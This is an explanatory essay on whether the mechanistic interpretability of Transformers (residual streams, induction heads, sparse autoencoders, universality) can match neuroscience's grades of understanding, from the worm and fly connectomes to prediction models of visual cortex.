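# Can the mechanistic study of Transformers match what neuroscience knows of brains, and how soon?

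## How a Transformer computes and how researchers look inside it

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained neural network does by studying its internal parts and how they interact. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the goal as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. Much of this work now focuses on the Transformer, a 2017 network design that underlies today's large language models, including ChatGPT and Claude.

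Researchers in the field often compare their work to neuroscience. Both disciplines study systems whose parts nobody designed one by one, and both learn by recording activity and by damaging or altering parts to see what changes. Unlike neuroscientists, however, researchers studying a Transformer can read every number in it. How useful that is depends on what those numbers are.

### From a token to a prediction

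A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. As an example, we can follow the last token, "cat", of the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" through the network.

The model first looks up the vector, or list of numbers, for "cat" in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that supplied much of the field's terminology. Each token in the text has its own residual stream, a running vector that starts as the token's embedding vector and that every layer reads from and adds to.

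A layer has two blocks. The first contains several attention heads and the second is an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Each block reads the residual stream, computes a new vector and adds it back in. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), lightly adapted:

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is a token's residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention heads and f(l) is the output of the MLP block. The formula leaves out a rescaling step that comes before each block. Since every layer only adds, the vector after the last layer L is one long sum, a form that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also uses:

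h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + f(1) + … + a(L) + f(L)

This lets researchers work out how much each term contributed to the result, but the terms aren't necessarily independent. A later block can cancel what an earlier one wrote by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of the model do this.

Attention heads move information from one token to another. A head turns the current token's residual stream into a short vector, the query, and turns the streams of the current and earlier tokens into keys. The dot product of the query and each key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results) gives each of those tokens a score. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. When a head puts a large weight on a token, researchers say that the head attends to that token. The head then takes a weighted average of a third set of vectors,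 the values, and projects the result into the current token's residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the information comes from, while the values and the final projection determine what information the head moves. A model has many heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) lists 144 for the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 1,024 for a research model with 6.9 billion parameters.

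The MLP block moves nothing between positions. It works on one token at a time, and it consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. If x is the residual stream as the block reads it, a single neuron contributes

σ(x · r) w

The dot product of x with a fixed vector r measures how well the input matches the pattern the neuron responds to. The activation function σ lets large positive values through and holds negative ones near zero. The neuron multiplies a second fixed vector w by the resulting number and adds the scaled vector to the stream. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) treats r as the key to a memory entry and w as its stored content.

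Current models mostly use a variant. Gated units have largely replaced the older kind, as *Prox* (2026) notes, and a gated neuron has two reading vectors instead of one. In the form that *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out, it contributes

Swish(x · g) (x · r) w

where Swish is a smooth activation function and g is the gate vector. The second factor can be negative, so a gated neuron can push the stream strongly along w or strongly against it.

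After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector for "cat" into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A competent model should assign a good share of the probability to "sat".

### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

Anyone with a copy of a model can read all its weights, the fixed numbers in those matrices and vectors, and record all its activations, the numbers produced when it runs on a particular text. These numbers alone don't explain how the model works, for the same reason that machine code is harder to understand than source code. In his 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled program, the network design to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the computer's memory. An engineer who opens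 an unfamiliar compiled program can see every instruction but no variable names, and has to work out which parts of memory belong together and what each one stands for. A network is harder in one respect, because training goes directly from an objective to the weights and there was never any source code to recover, as Olah explained in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*.

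Testing the model on many inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token texts.

Elhage and colleagues met a purer form of this difficulty in a toy Transformer with one layer of attention heads and no MLP block. They multiplied out its weights until each entry related one token to another, for instance by how much attending to the first raises the logit of the second. After that, nothing in the model was mysterious. But just one of the resulting tables had about 2.5 billion entries, and they conceded that nobody could hold the whole thing in their head. They fairly compared the result to understanding a giant linear regression, which is less than most people want from an explanation.

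### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Researchers looking for something shorter start with features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a model represents, often as a direction in its activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of a curve detector, which responds to curves in the images a vision model is shown. Olah concedes that features are hard to define well, because a definition limited to properties people can name would exclude any that people don't understand. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation, such as curve detectors feeding into later neurons that respond to more complex shapes.

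Researchers can't identify a network's features simply by going through its neurons, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that appear unrelated, such as cars and cats. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes most neurons as polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, and they stay distinguishable as long as no two occur at once. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more directions that are nearly at right angles to one another.

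A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo this. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Sawant and Krejčí give the standard form:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector x holds the model's activations at one point in the network, z holds the strength of each feature on the list, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from those features. Training favours keeping x̂ close to x and nearly all entries of z at zero. The list can be 32 times as long as x, so an SAE for 1,000 activations could have 32,000 features, perhaps including one for politeness, and would use only a small number of them on any one token.

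The methods described so far only observe the network. To find out what a part causes, researchers interfere with it. Ablation means switching off a part to see what changes, much like studying a lesion in neuroscience. For example, researchers might set one head's output to zero and count how many predictions go wrong. Yin and Steinhardt prefer to replace the output with its average over many texts, because a zero can push the rest of the network into states that never arise in normal use.

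Activation patching is a more precise method that replaces an internal value from one run of a model with the corresponding value from another. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers run the sentence again with different names, copy one head's output from the second run into the first, and check whether the prediction changes. If it does, that head carries information about the names.

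### A worked example: the induction head

The best-known circuit in a language model dates from the early work at Anthropic in 2021 and 2022. It completes repeated sequences. If token A came before token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B.

Sawant and Krejčí illustrate it with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later arrives at "Aunt" again. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends at every position to the token one place back and copies its identity forward, so the residual stream at "Sally" also carries the information that "Aunt" came before. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the second "Aunt" and compares it with keys that depend on what the previous-token head wrote. The best match is at "Sally", because "Aunt" precedes it. The induction head attends there and copies that token, which raises the logit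 for "Sally".

An ordinary one-layer model can't do this. A head's score for two tokens depends only on their two residual streams, and the stream at "Sally" contains no information about the previous token until an earlier head writes it there.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a two-layer model without MLP blocks. They gave it sequences of random tokens repeated three times, so the ordinary statistics of language couldn't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights and found that every induction head had the mathematical signature of matching and copying that the proposed algorithm requires. But the first description was slightly too simple. After fixing a bug in their software, they reported that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, while the simplest version of the algorithm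 requires only the last one.

Within three months, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made a much bigger claim in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. They measured it by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In dozens of models, this improvement appeared abruptly after some 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, during the same period in which induction heads formed. One-layer models ordinarily show no such jump, but they did once the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could form induction heads. Ablating the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of this improvement. For large models, the researchers had only correlational evidence, which they clearly acknowledged.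 Neel Nanda, who worked on both papers, said on the podcast AXRP in 2023 that they had found the circuit in every Transformer they had examined, up to about 13 billion parameters.

Later work has not overturned the account of how induction heads work, but it has narrowed the claim about their role in in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. In 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, success at learning a task from examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little harm as ablating random heads, provided that the strongest function-vector heads stayed intact. Most of the disagreement with the 2022 result comes from a difference in measurement, because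 that result was based on improvement between the 50th and the 500th token, which is not the same as learning a task.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model but excluded from its training objective the tokens that an induction circuit could have predicted, which were 31.7% of the total. It was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences. On 34 tasks that call for a new answer instead of a copied one, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the examples in the prompt never contained the right answer, it scored higher than the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. So a model with much weaker induction heads can still learn tasks from examples.

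Copying is still a large part of what language models do. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus have appeared earlier in the same stretch of text. The original ablation result holds up well for tasks that consist of spotting repeats. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing the induction heads reduced two small models to chance on synthetic sequences, while zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that induction heads and function-vector heads both contribute, but function-vector heads matter more for learning from examples.

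The induction head is a circuit that researchers can describe step by step and have tested in several ways, but it accounts for a small part of what a language model does. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues said they had had very little success in understanding them. Efforts to do better led to sparse autoencoders. In an essay on interpretability, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that understanding the inside of these systems was impossible. The remaining questions are how well researchers can come to understand Transformers, compared with what neuroscientists know of brains, and how soon.

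## What neuroscience has achieved

Neuroscientists can explain the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve almost completely, but they cannot yet explain everything a worm with 302 neurons does. "The level of neuroscience" therefore depends on which result we pick, so we need a finer scale to compare neuroscience with the study of Transformers.

Neuroscientists have mostly tried to reach four grades of understanding. The wiring grade is a list of the parts and which connect to which. The mechanism grade is an explanation of how particular parts produce one chosen behaviour, tested by interfering with those parts. The prediction grade is a model that forecasts the activity of a whole region, including its responses to new inputs. The whole-system grade is an explanation of how the entire nervous system produces what the animal does. (David Marr's levels of analysis separate kinds of question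 rather than measure how much is known.) Researchers needn't reach the grades in order. Hodgkin and Huxley had a mechanism for the nerve impulse decades before anyone had a wiring map, and a model can predict a region's activity well even when its makers have little idea why it works.

### Wiring

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system, or part of one, and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the first in 1986, for the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They took about 15 years and did much of the tracing by hand. Their map covers 302 neurons and about 5,000 chemical synapses.

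A fruit fly has over 500 times as many neurons, so tracing them by hand was not feasible. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe the software Google built to trace them. It starts at a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same cell. In 2020 their team and its collaborators released a checked map of half a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons and 21 million connections. The first map of a whole adult fly brain followed in 2024 and covers about 140,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

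Two maps from 2026 add the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so researchers can now follow a pathway from the eyes to the legs. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presents the male map, which has 166,691 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections and took a decade to make. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* presents the female map. After software had traced the cells, 155 proofreaders spent 3.5 years correcting the software's mistakes, a total of 38.6 person-years. Even so, the team has identified the cells on both sides of only 18% of the synapses, and the sample lacks the lamina, the outermost part of the fly's visual system.

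Researchers have mapped the wiring of only fragments of mammalian brains. The largest well-studied fragment comes from MICrONS, a project that a US intelligence research agency began funding in 2016. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, published in 2025, describes about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain, with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Unlike the makers of the fly maps, the researchers had first recorded some 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive and watching videos, so they could compare how neurons connect with what they respond to. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. However, proofreaders have corrected the reconstructions of only a subset of the cells.

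A complete map of a vertebrate brain may come soon. Januszewski and Jain expect a fully proofread map of the larval zebrafish brain, and they have released a preliminary dataset that combines wiring and activity from the same fish. They consider a map of the human brain out of reach for now. The human brain has 86 billion neurons and, according to Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved*, some 100 trillion synapses.

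A wiring map doesn't directly give the strength of each synapse. It also leaves out the electrical properties of each neuron and the effects of chemicals that spread between cells without passing through a synapse. To work around these gaps, the team behind the female fly map treated the whole nervous system as a linear network and used the number of synapses as a stand-in for strength. They then estimated how much every neuron influences every other, which produced about 24 billion scores. The scores suggest that a fly's motor neurons are influenced mostly by sensors in the same body part, with longer connections coordinating these local loops. This is an interesting hypothesis, but the team rightly warns that the scores are no substitute for experiments. In a Transformer, researchers can read the strength of every connection directly.

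### A mechanism for one behaviour

The nerve impulse is probably the best-explained phenomenon in neuroscience. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied it in the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre wide enough to hold an electrode. They used a feedback circuit to hold the voltage across the membrane at a chosen value and measured the current that flowed. From these measurements they built an equation for the voltage V:

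C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current the experimenter injects. The other three terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a small leak current. Each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the routes for sodium and potassium are open. Each has its own equation, which depends on V.

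An impulse begins when a small rise in V makes m rise quickly, which lets sodium rush in and push V up further. More slowly, h falls and shuts off the sodium, while n rises and lets potassium out, which brings V back down. Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted the equations to membrane held at fixed voltages, so the speed of a travelling impulse was an independent test. They calculated 18.8 metres per second and measured 21.2. They had first recorded an impulse from inside the axon in 1939 and published the equations in 1952, so the work took 13 years, including the Second World War. As The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* explains well, this counts as understanding because four variables are few enough for a person to run the model in their head.

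The next case is the visual cortex, where David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the late 1950s and continued for 25 years. Purves, in *The Visual System and the Brain*, calls their work the greatest single influence on how neuroscientists of the period thought about the brain. In the primary visual cortex, or V1, they found neurons that respond to an edge or bar only at a particular angle. Some of these, which they called simple cells, also need the bar to be in a particular place. In 1962 they proposed that a simple cell adds up inputs from a group of cells in the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex. Each of these thalamic cells has a small round receptive field (the part of the scene that affects it), and the fields lie in a row. A bar along the row excites all of the inputs at once, while a bar across it excites only a few.

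A complex cell responds to a bar of the right angle anywhere in its receptive field, whether the bar is light or dark. The usual model of this dates from 1985:

R = (k₁ · s)² + (k₂ · s)²

Here s is the image, and k₁ and k₂ are striped filters at the same angle, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle from the other. If the bar moves, one term falls as the other rises. Squaring makes the response the same for light and dark bars.

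In 1995, Clay Reid and Jose-Manuel Alonso tested Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 proposal about simple cells by recording from thalamic and cortical neurons at the same time. The connections largely followed the predicted pattern, but they are only part of the mechanism. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk from about 2004, Olshausen cited evidence that the thalamus supplies less than 5% of the excitatory input to the layer of V1 where its fibres mainly arrive, and accounts for less than 35% of a neuron's response. Most of the rest comes from other neurons in the cortex.

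The crab's stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 26 neurons that moves the muscles of the stomach. One of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, has three phases that repeat about once a second, and the ganglion keeps producing it in a dish. A pacemaker neuron fires a burst and inhibits two other groups of neurons. When the burst ends, both groups rebound, the faster one firing first, and then the pacemaker fires again. Researchers worked this out in crabs and lobsters between the late 1960s and the early 1980s. The strongest tests came from John Miller and Allen Selverston, who killed single neurons by filling them with a dye and shining light on them, and watched what happened to the rhythm.

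In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of the pyloric circuit, each with a different combination of neuron properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000 of them matched recordings from lobsters on every measure the researchers used, although their parameters were often very different. A synapse could be strong in one matching version and nearly absent in another. In 2006 David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder found variation in real animals too. They measured the same identified neuron in different crabs, and some of its conductances differed two- to fourfold.

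So a perfect list of one crab's parameters would not show which ones matter, and averaging the parameters of many crabs might give a circuit that doesn't work. The explanation in terms of inhibition and rebound is much shorter than the list and holds for all the crabs.

Two newer cases involve larger brains. A fly tracks its heading with a ring of neurons, and a single bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. In the mid-1990s, theorists had proposed such a ring for rats, in which neighbouring neurons excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other, so only one bump can survive. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw the bump in flies in 2015. Two years later, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a second bump on the ring, and the original disappeared, as the theory predicts. In September 2026, a team led from Columbia University published the wiring of a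 hindbrain circuit that the elephantnose fish uses to learn to predict some of its own sensory signals. Januszewski and Jain, whose group helped to map the circuit, call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far.

Researchers chose all of these circuits partly because they are small or unusually orderly. It isn't clear that the same methods would work on less orderly circuits, and they revealed little when Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried them on a microprocessor in 2017.

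### Predicting a whole region

Neuroscientists have studied V1 more than almost any other part of the cortex, so it is the natural place to look for an account of a whole region. In 2005, Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that as much as 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini et al., 2005), a review to which Olshausen contributed, gives the two factors behind this estimate.

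One factor is the share of neurons that experimenters had properly sampled. An electrode tends to find neurons that fire often. But the brain's energy supply allows an average of only about one impulse per second in the primate cortex, and the neurons in published studies were usually busier than that. In his talk, Olshausen estimated that experimenters had missed 50 to 60% of neurons because they fire too rarely, 5 to 10% because their signals are small and another 5 to 10% because they didn't respond to the stimuli on offer. Allowing for overlap, he thought it generous to say that they had adequately sampled 40%. The other factor is how well the standard models predict those neurons when the animal sees natural scenes. The models explained 30 to 40% of the variation in their responses. Multiplying the two gives

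0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

or roughly 15% understood.

This is a rough estimate. The sampling factor comes from an argument about energy, not a count of neurons, and the multiplication treats the neurons that experimenters missed as wholly unexplained. The prediction factor is better grounded, because it comes from direct tests of models against recordings by Jack Gallant and his collaborators. Elsewhere in the same review, Gallant put the best models of V1 at about 40% of the explainable variance, the non-noise part of a neuron's variation, which a perfect model could predict. For V4, an area further along the visual pathway, he gave about 10%. In the thalamic relay, by contrast, a linear model predicted nearly every event in the response.

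Later surveys have mostly supported the worry about sampling. Saskia de Vries, Jérôme Lecoq and Michael Buice led a study at the Allen Institute that recorded about 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Fewer than 10% behaved as the textbook model predicts, according to Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds*. Of the others, about a third didn't respond reliably to anything the researchers showed. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex* (Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg, 2019) modelled 355 neurons in macaques without first discarding the difficult ones. The correlation between predicted and actual firing rates, adjusted for noise, was 0.56 for all the neurons and 0.69 for those that fired more than five times a second, so quiet neurons, which are harder to find, were also harder to predict.

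Predictions of neurons' responses have improved a lot since 2005, mainly because researchers now train artificial neural networks on the recordings. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (*A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, 2025) recorded 29,608 neurons in V1 while showing mice tens of thousands of natural images. Their network explained 73% of the explainable variance, while an older type of model explained 31%, about the same as such models did twenty years earlier. On existing recordings from monkeys, their network explained 56%. However, they left out neurons that didn't respond reliably to repeated images, which removed about half of the mouse neurons, leaving 14,504.

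Multiplying these figures, as Olshausen and Field did, gives an explained share of about 0.36 for the mouse (0.49 × 0.73) and, if 40% is still a fair figure for sampling, about 0.22 for the monkey (0.4 × 0.56). The unexplained share has therefore fallen from 85% to roughly 65% in mice and 80% in monkeys. These estimates somewhat overstate the progress, because Du and colleagues used still images, while the 2005 figures came from moving natural scenes, for which responses are harder to predict.

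Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, modeled how neurons in mice respond to moving scenes. They recorded about 135,000 neurons across several visual areas in 14 mice and trained the shared core of a network on eight of the mice. The network needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to reach a noise-adjusted correlation of 0.65, while a network trained on that mouse alone needed over an hour. The adapted network also predicted responses to kinds of stimuli that were absent from its training, such as drifting stripes and moving dots. A correlation of 0.65 corresponds to roughly 42% of the explainable variance. That is impressive for neurons in several areas that the researchers had not picked by hand, but it leaves more than half of that variance unexplained.

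These predictions don't necessarily bring understanding. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives an example from medicine. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches, so an algorithm could use the headaches to predict the relief. But curing the headache with a painkiller wouldn't bring the symptoms back, because the relief comes from dopamine. A network that predicts V1 could likewise be relying on features that don't cause its responses, and the network is itself hard to interpret.

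Du and colleagues have gone furthest towards fixing this. They shrank their network to a separate small model for each neuron, with only two layers of filters, and lost almost no accuracy. The first layer has 16 simple filters, many of them striped like those in the classical models. The second needs about 32 filters per neuron in mice and only seven in monkeys. Using the small models, they traced a neuron's tolerance for different samples of the same texture mainly to the last step, which pools over a patch of the image. This is a hypothesis about mechanism that researchers could test in an animal.

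### The whole nervous system

Forty years after the full wiring map of the worm appeared, nobody can derive the worm's behaviour from it, but the map has helped researchers explain particular behaviours. Before the full map appeared, Martin Chalfie and colleagues used parts of it to work out how a worm backs away from a touch on the head and moves forward after a touch on the tail. They confirmed the circuit in 1985 by killing its neurons one type at a time with a laser. Researchers have since explained a number of other behaviours in similar ways.

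In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues showed part of the reason by activating the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recording how others responded, for more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring. Some signals travelled without a synapse, through small proteins that one neuron releases and another detects at a distance. These chemicals can also change what a circuit does from one hour to the next. Physiologists had already found this in the crab's ganglion, so it is hard to call even its 26 neurons fully explained.

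Models built on the fly's connectome have worked better than this history might suggest. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons. They used the map only for the connections and for whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and they gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts fired. The model also predicted which neurons in between were involved, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of these predictions. In the same year Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and trained its unknown connection strengths until it could detect motion. The activity of its simulated neurons matched recordings from 26 earlier studies, which the researchers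 had not used in training.

Both results suggest that wiring explains much about a circuit when the circuit's task is clear, as in tasting sugar or detecting motion. Neither model includes learning, hunger or the choice between courting and fleeing, so they are still far from explaining the fly as a whole.

### Which grades, for which animals, and how long it took

The table gives the best cases, with years counted from the start of the project or line of research. Those starting points are partly a matter of judgement, so the figures are approximate.

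| Grade | Animal | What researchers have | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Worm | All 302 neurons (1986) | 15 |
| Wiring | Fruit fly | Male brain and nerve cord (2026) | 10 |
| Wiring | Mouse | A cubic millimetre of cortex, partly proofread (2025) | 9 |
| Mechanism | Squid | The nerve impulse (1952) | 13 |
| Mechanism | Crab and lobster | The pyloric rhythm (early 1980s) | 15 |
| Mechanism | Fruit fly | The sense of heading (2017) | 20 from the theory, 2 from the first recording |
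| Prediction | Mouse | 73% of explainable variance in the reliable half of V1 neurons (2025) | Over 60 from the first recordings in V1 |
| Prediction | Monkey | 56% of explainable variance in V1 (2025) | Over 60 from the first recordings in V1 |
| Whole system | None | The worm comes closest | 40 since the map, and counting |

Neuroscientists have reached the wiring grade for the worm and the fly, and the mechanism grade for selected behaviours in many animals. They have partly reached the prediction grade for the visual cortex of mice and monkeys, and they haven't reached the whole-system grade for anything. Finding a good mechanism has typically taken one or two decades, and getting the data was often the slow part. For example, theorists proposed the ring model in the 1990s, but researchers couldn't run the decisive experiment until they could watch and control the right neurons in a living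 fly.

Matching neuroscience is therefore a more modest goal for Transformer research than it may sound. It would require tested mechanisms for a good number of behaviours, and a model that people can follow and that predicts at least half of what some large part of the network does. It would not require a full account of a large language model, because neuroscientists do not have a full account of even a worm's nervous system.

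## The view that Transformers can be understood, and sooner than brains

Some researchers who study Transformers expect to understand them sooner than brains, mainly because they have nearly all the data from the start. Neuroscientists have sometimes waited decades for the data to test a good idea. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the case in a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He admits that he knows little about neuroscience but is struck by how much easier his own job is.

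### What researchers can do with a network

Researchers can record how every neuron in a network responds to millions of inputs. The recordings contain no noise, and researchers can return to the same unchanged neurons to look for anything they missed. A neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's neurons, and only for as long as the animal and the equipment last. The MICrONS team recorded some 75,000 neurons in one mouse, and Olshausen thought that decades of experiments had adequately sampled only 40% of V1.

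Researchers also know every connection in a Transformer and its strength. The worm's wiring map took 15 years to make, and even the new maps of the fly only count synapses, which is an indirect measure of strength. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used the weights of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, to study neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. Each of these neurons has positive weights from simpler curve detectors at similar angles, laid out along the path of the curve, and negative weights from detectors at opposing angles. Hubel and Wiesel proposed a similar arrangement for simple cells in the visual cortex in 1962, and it took neuroscientists 33 years to test it directly.

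Neuroscientists can silence or activate neurons with light (optogenetics). In a network, researchers can set any neuron to any value, and they can change a single weight and then undo the change. Olah gives three examples from 2018 to 2021. One team removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, and another stopped a game-playing agent from detecting one type of enemy without harming its other skills. Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large part of a network by hand and put it back into the network.

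Finally, everyone can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know that neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 detects cars, and they can build on thousands of similar findings. Two neuroscientists who study the same species work on different brains, and even the same identified neuron can differ two- to fourfold from one crab to the next. Neuroscientists also lose access to a neuron when the animal dies or the probe comes out.

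Two more advantages on Olah's list apply less well to Transformers. One is that image networks reuse the same neurons at every position in the picture, so InceptionV1 needs only about 1,000 distinct neurons for early vision, while human V1 has about 150 million. Transformers also reuse their weights at every position in a text, but even the medium-sized GPT-2 has 98,304 distinct neurons. The other advantage is feature visualization, which starts with random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen neuron fires strongly. Anything that appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more. Neuroscientists have tried the method with an artificial network as a proxy for the brain, but they can't be sure that the real neuron responds to everything in the image. Feature visualization is harder with text because words can't be adjusted a little at a time.

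*On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that AI systems should be easier to understand than living things because researchers have perfect access to them. In 2026 Olah addressed neuroscientists at Cosyne, a large conference in Lisbon. A neuroscientist who attended recalls in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) that Olah asked the audience for help and argued that if people can't figure out language models, they probably can't figure out the brain either. The neuroscientist agreed, but thought the talk was not well received, partly because many in the audience care more about animals than about intelligent systems in general.

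### Whether findings carry over to new models

A shared network is useful only while people still care about it. Fruit flies today are much like those of 1986, but companies often replace their language models. Findings can therefore accumulate only if similar features and circuits appear in one model after another, an idea researchers call universality.

Olah and colleagues made this deliberately speculative claim in 2020. They had seen curve detectors in four image networks of different designs but conceded that their evidence was anecdotal. If the claim is true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a periodic table of features and use it to look up the parts of each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope these stop changing every year.

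Induction heads are the best evidence for universality in language models, since Nanda and his collaborators found them in every Transformer they examined. The evidence from individual neurons is much weaker. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. For each neuron i in one version, they calculated

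excess(i) = average over the other versions of [max ρ(i, j) − max ρ̄(i, j)]

Here ρ(i, j) is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of another version over 100 million tokens, and the maximum picks out the best match. The second term is a baseline that uses random mixtures of the other version's neurons. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had an excess above 0.5. In the small model, the share was about 4%. The neurons that recurred were usually easy to interpret. For example, one responds almost exclusively when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical texts.

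Most neurons have no close counterpart in another training run, but the same features could still recur along different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) supports this for small Transformers, in which the features of two runs match after a rotation aligns one run's activations with the other's. If larger models behave the same way, a list of features could carry over to a new model after a rotation, but a diagram of which weights do what would carry over less well.

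Attention heads recur across training runs more often than neurons do, at least in some layers. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 26 designs, most of them 50 times each. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Deeper models were less consistent in their middle layers, and in later layers the inconsistent heads tended to matter more than their neighbours. These results are worrying for anyone who hopes to reuse circuit diagrams in much deeper models, since the largest model tested had 124 million parameters.

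For large models, most of the evidence concerns the overall similarity of representations. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they grow. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling which input was matched with which and calculating the score expected by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the networks still represented the same inputs as close to each other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself can make the convergence disappear, so the question remains open. *Convergence Without Understanding*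 (2026) finds that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represent their inputs similarly, but that the processing that follows is not similar.

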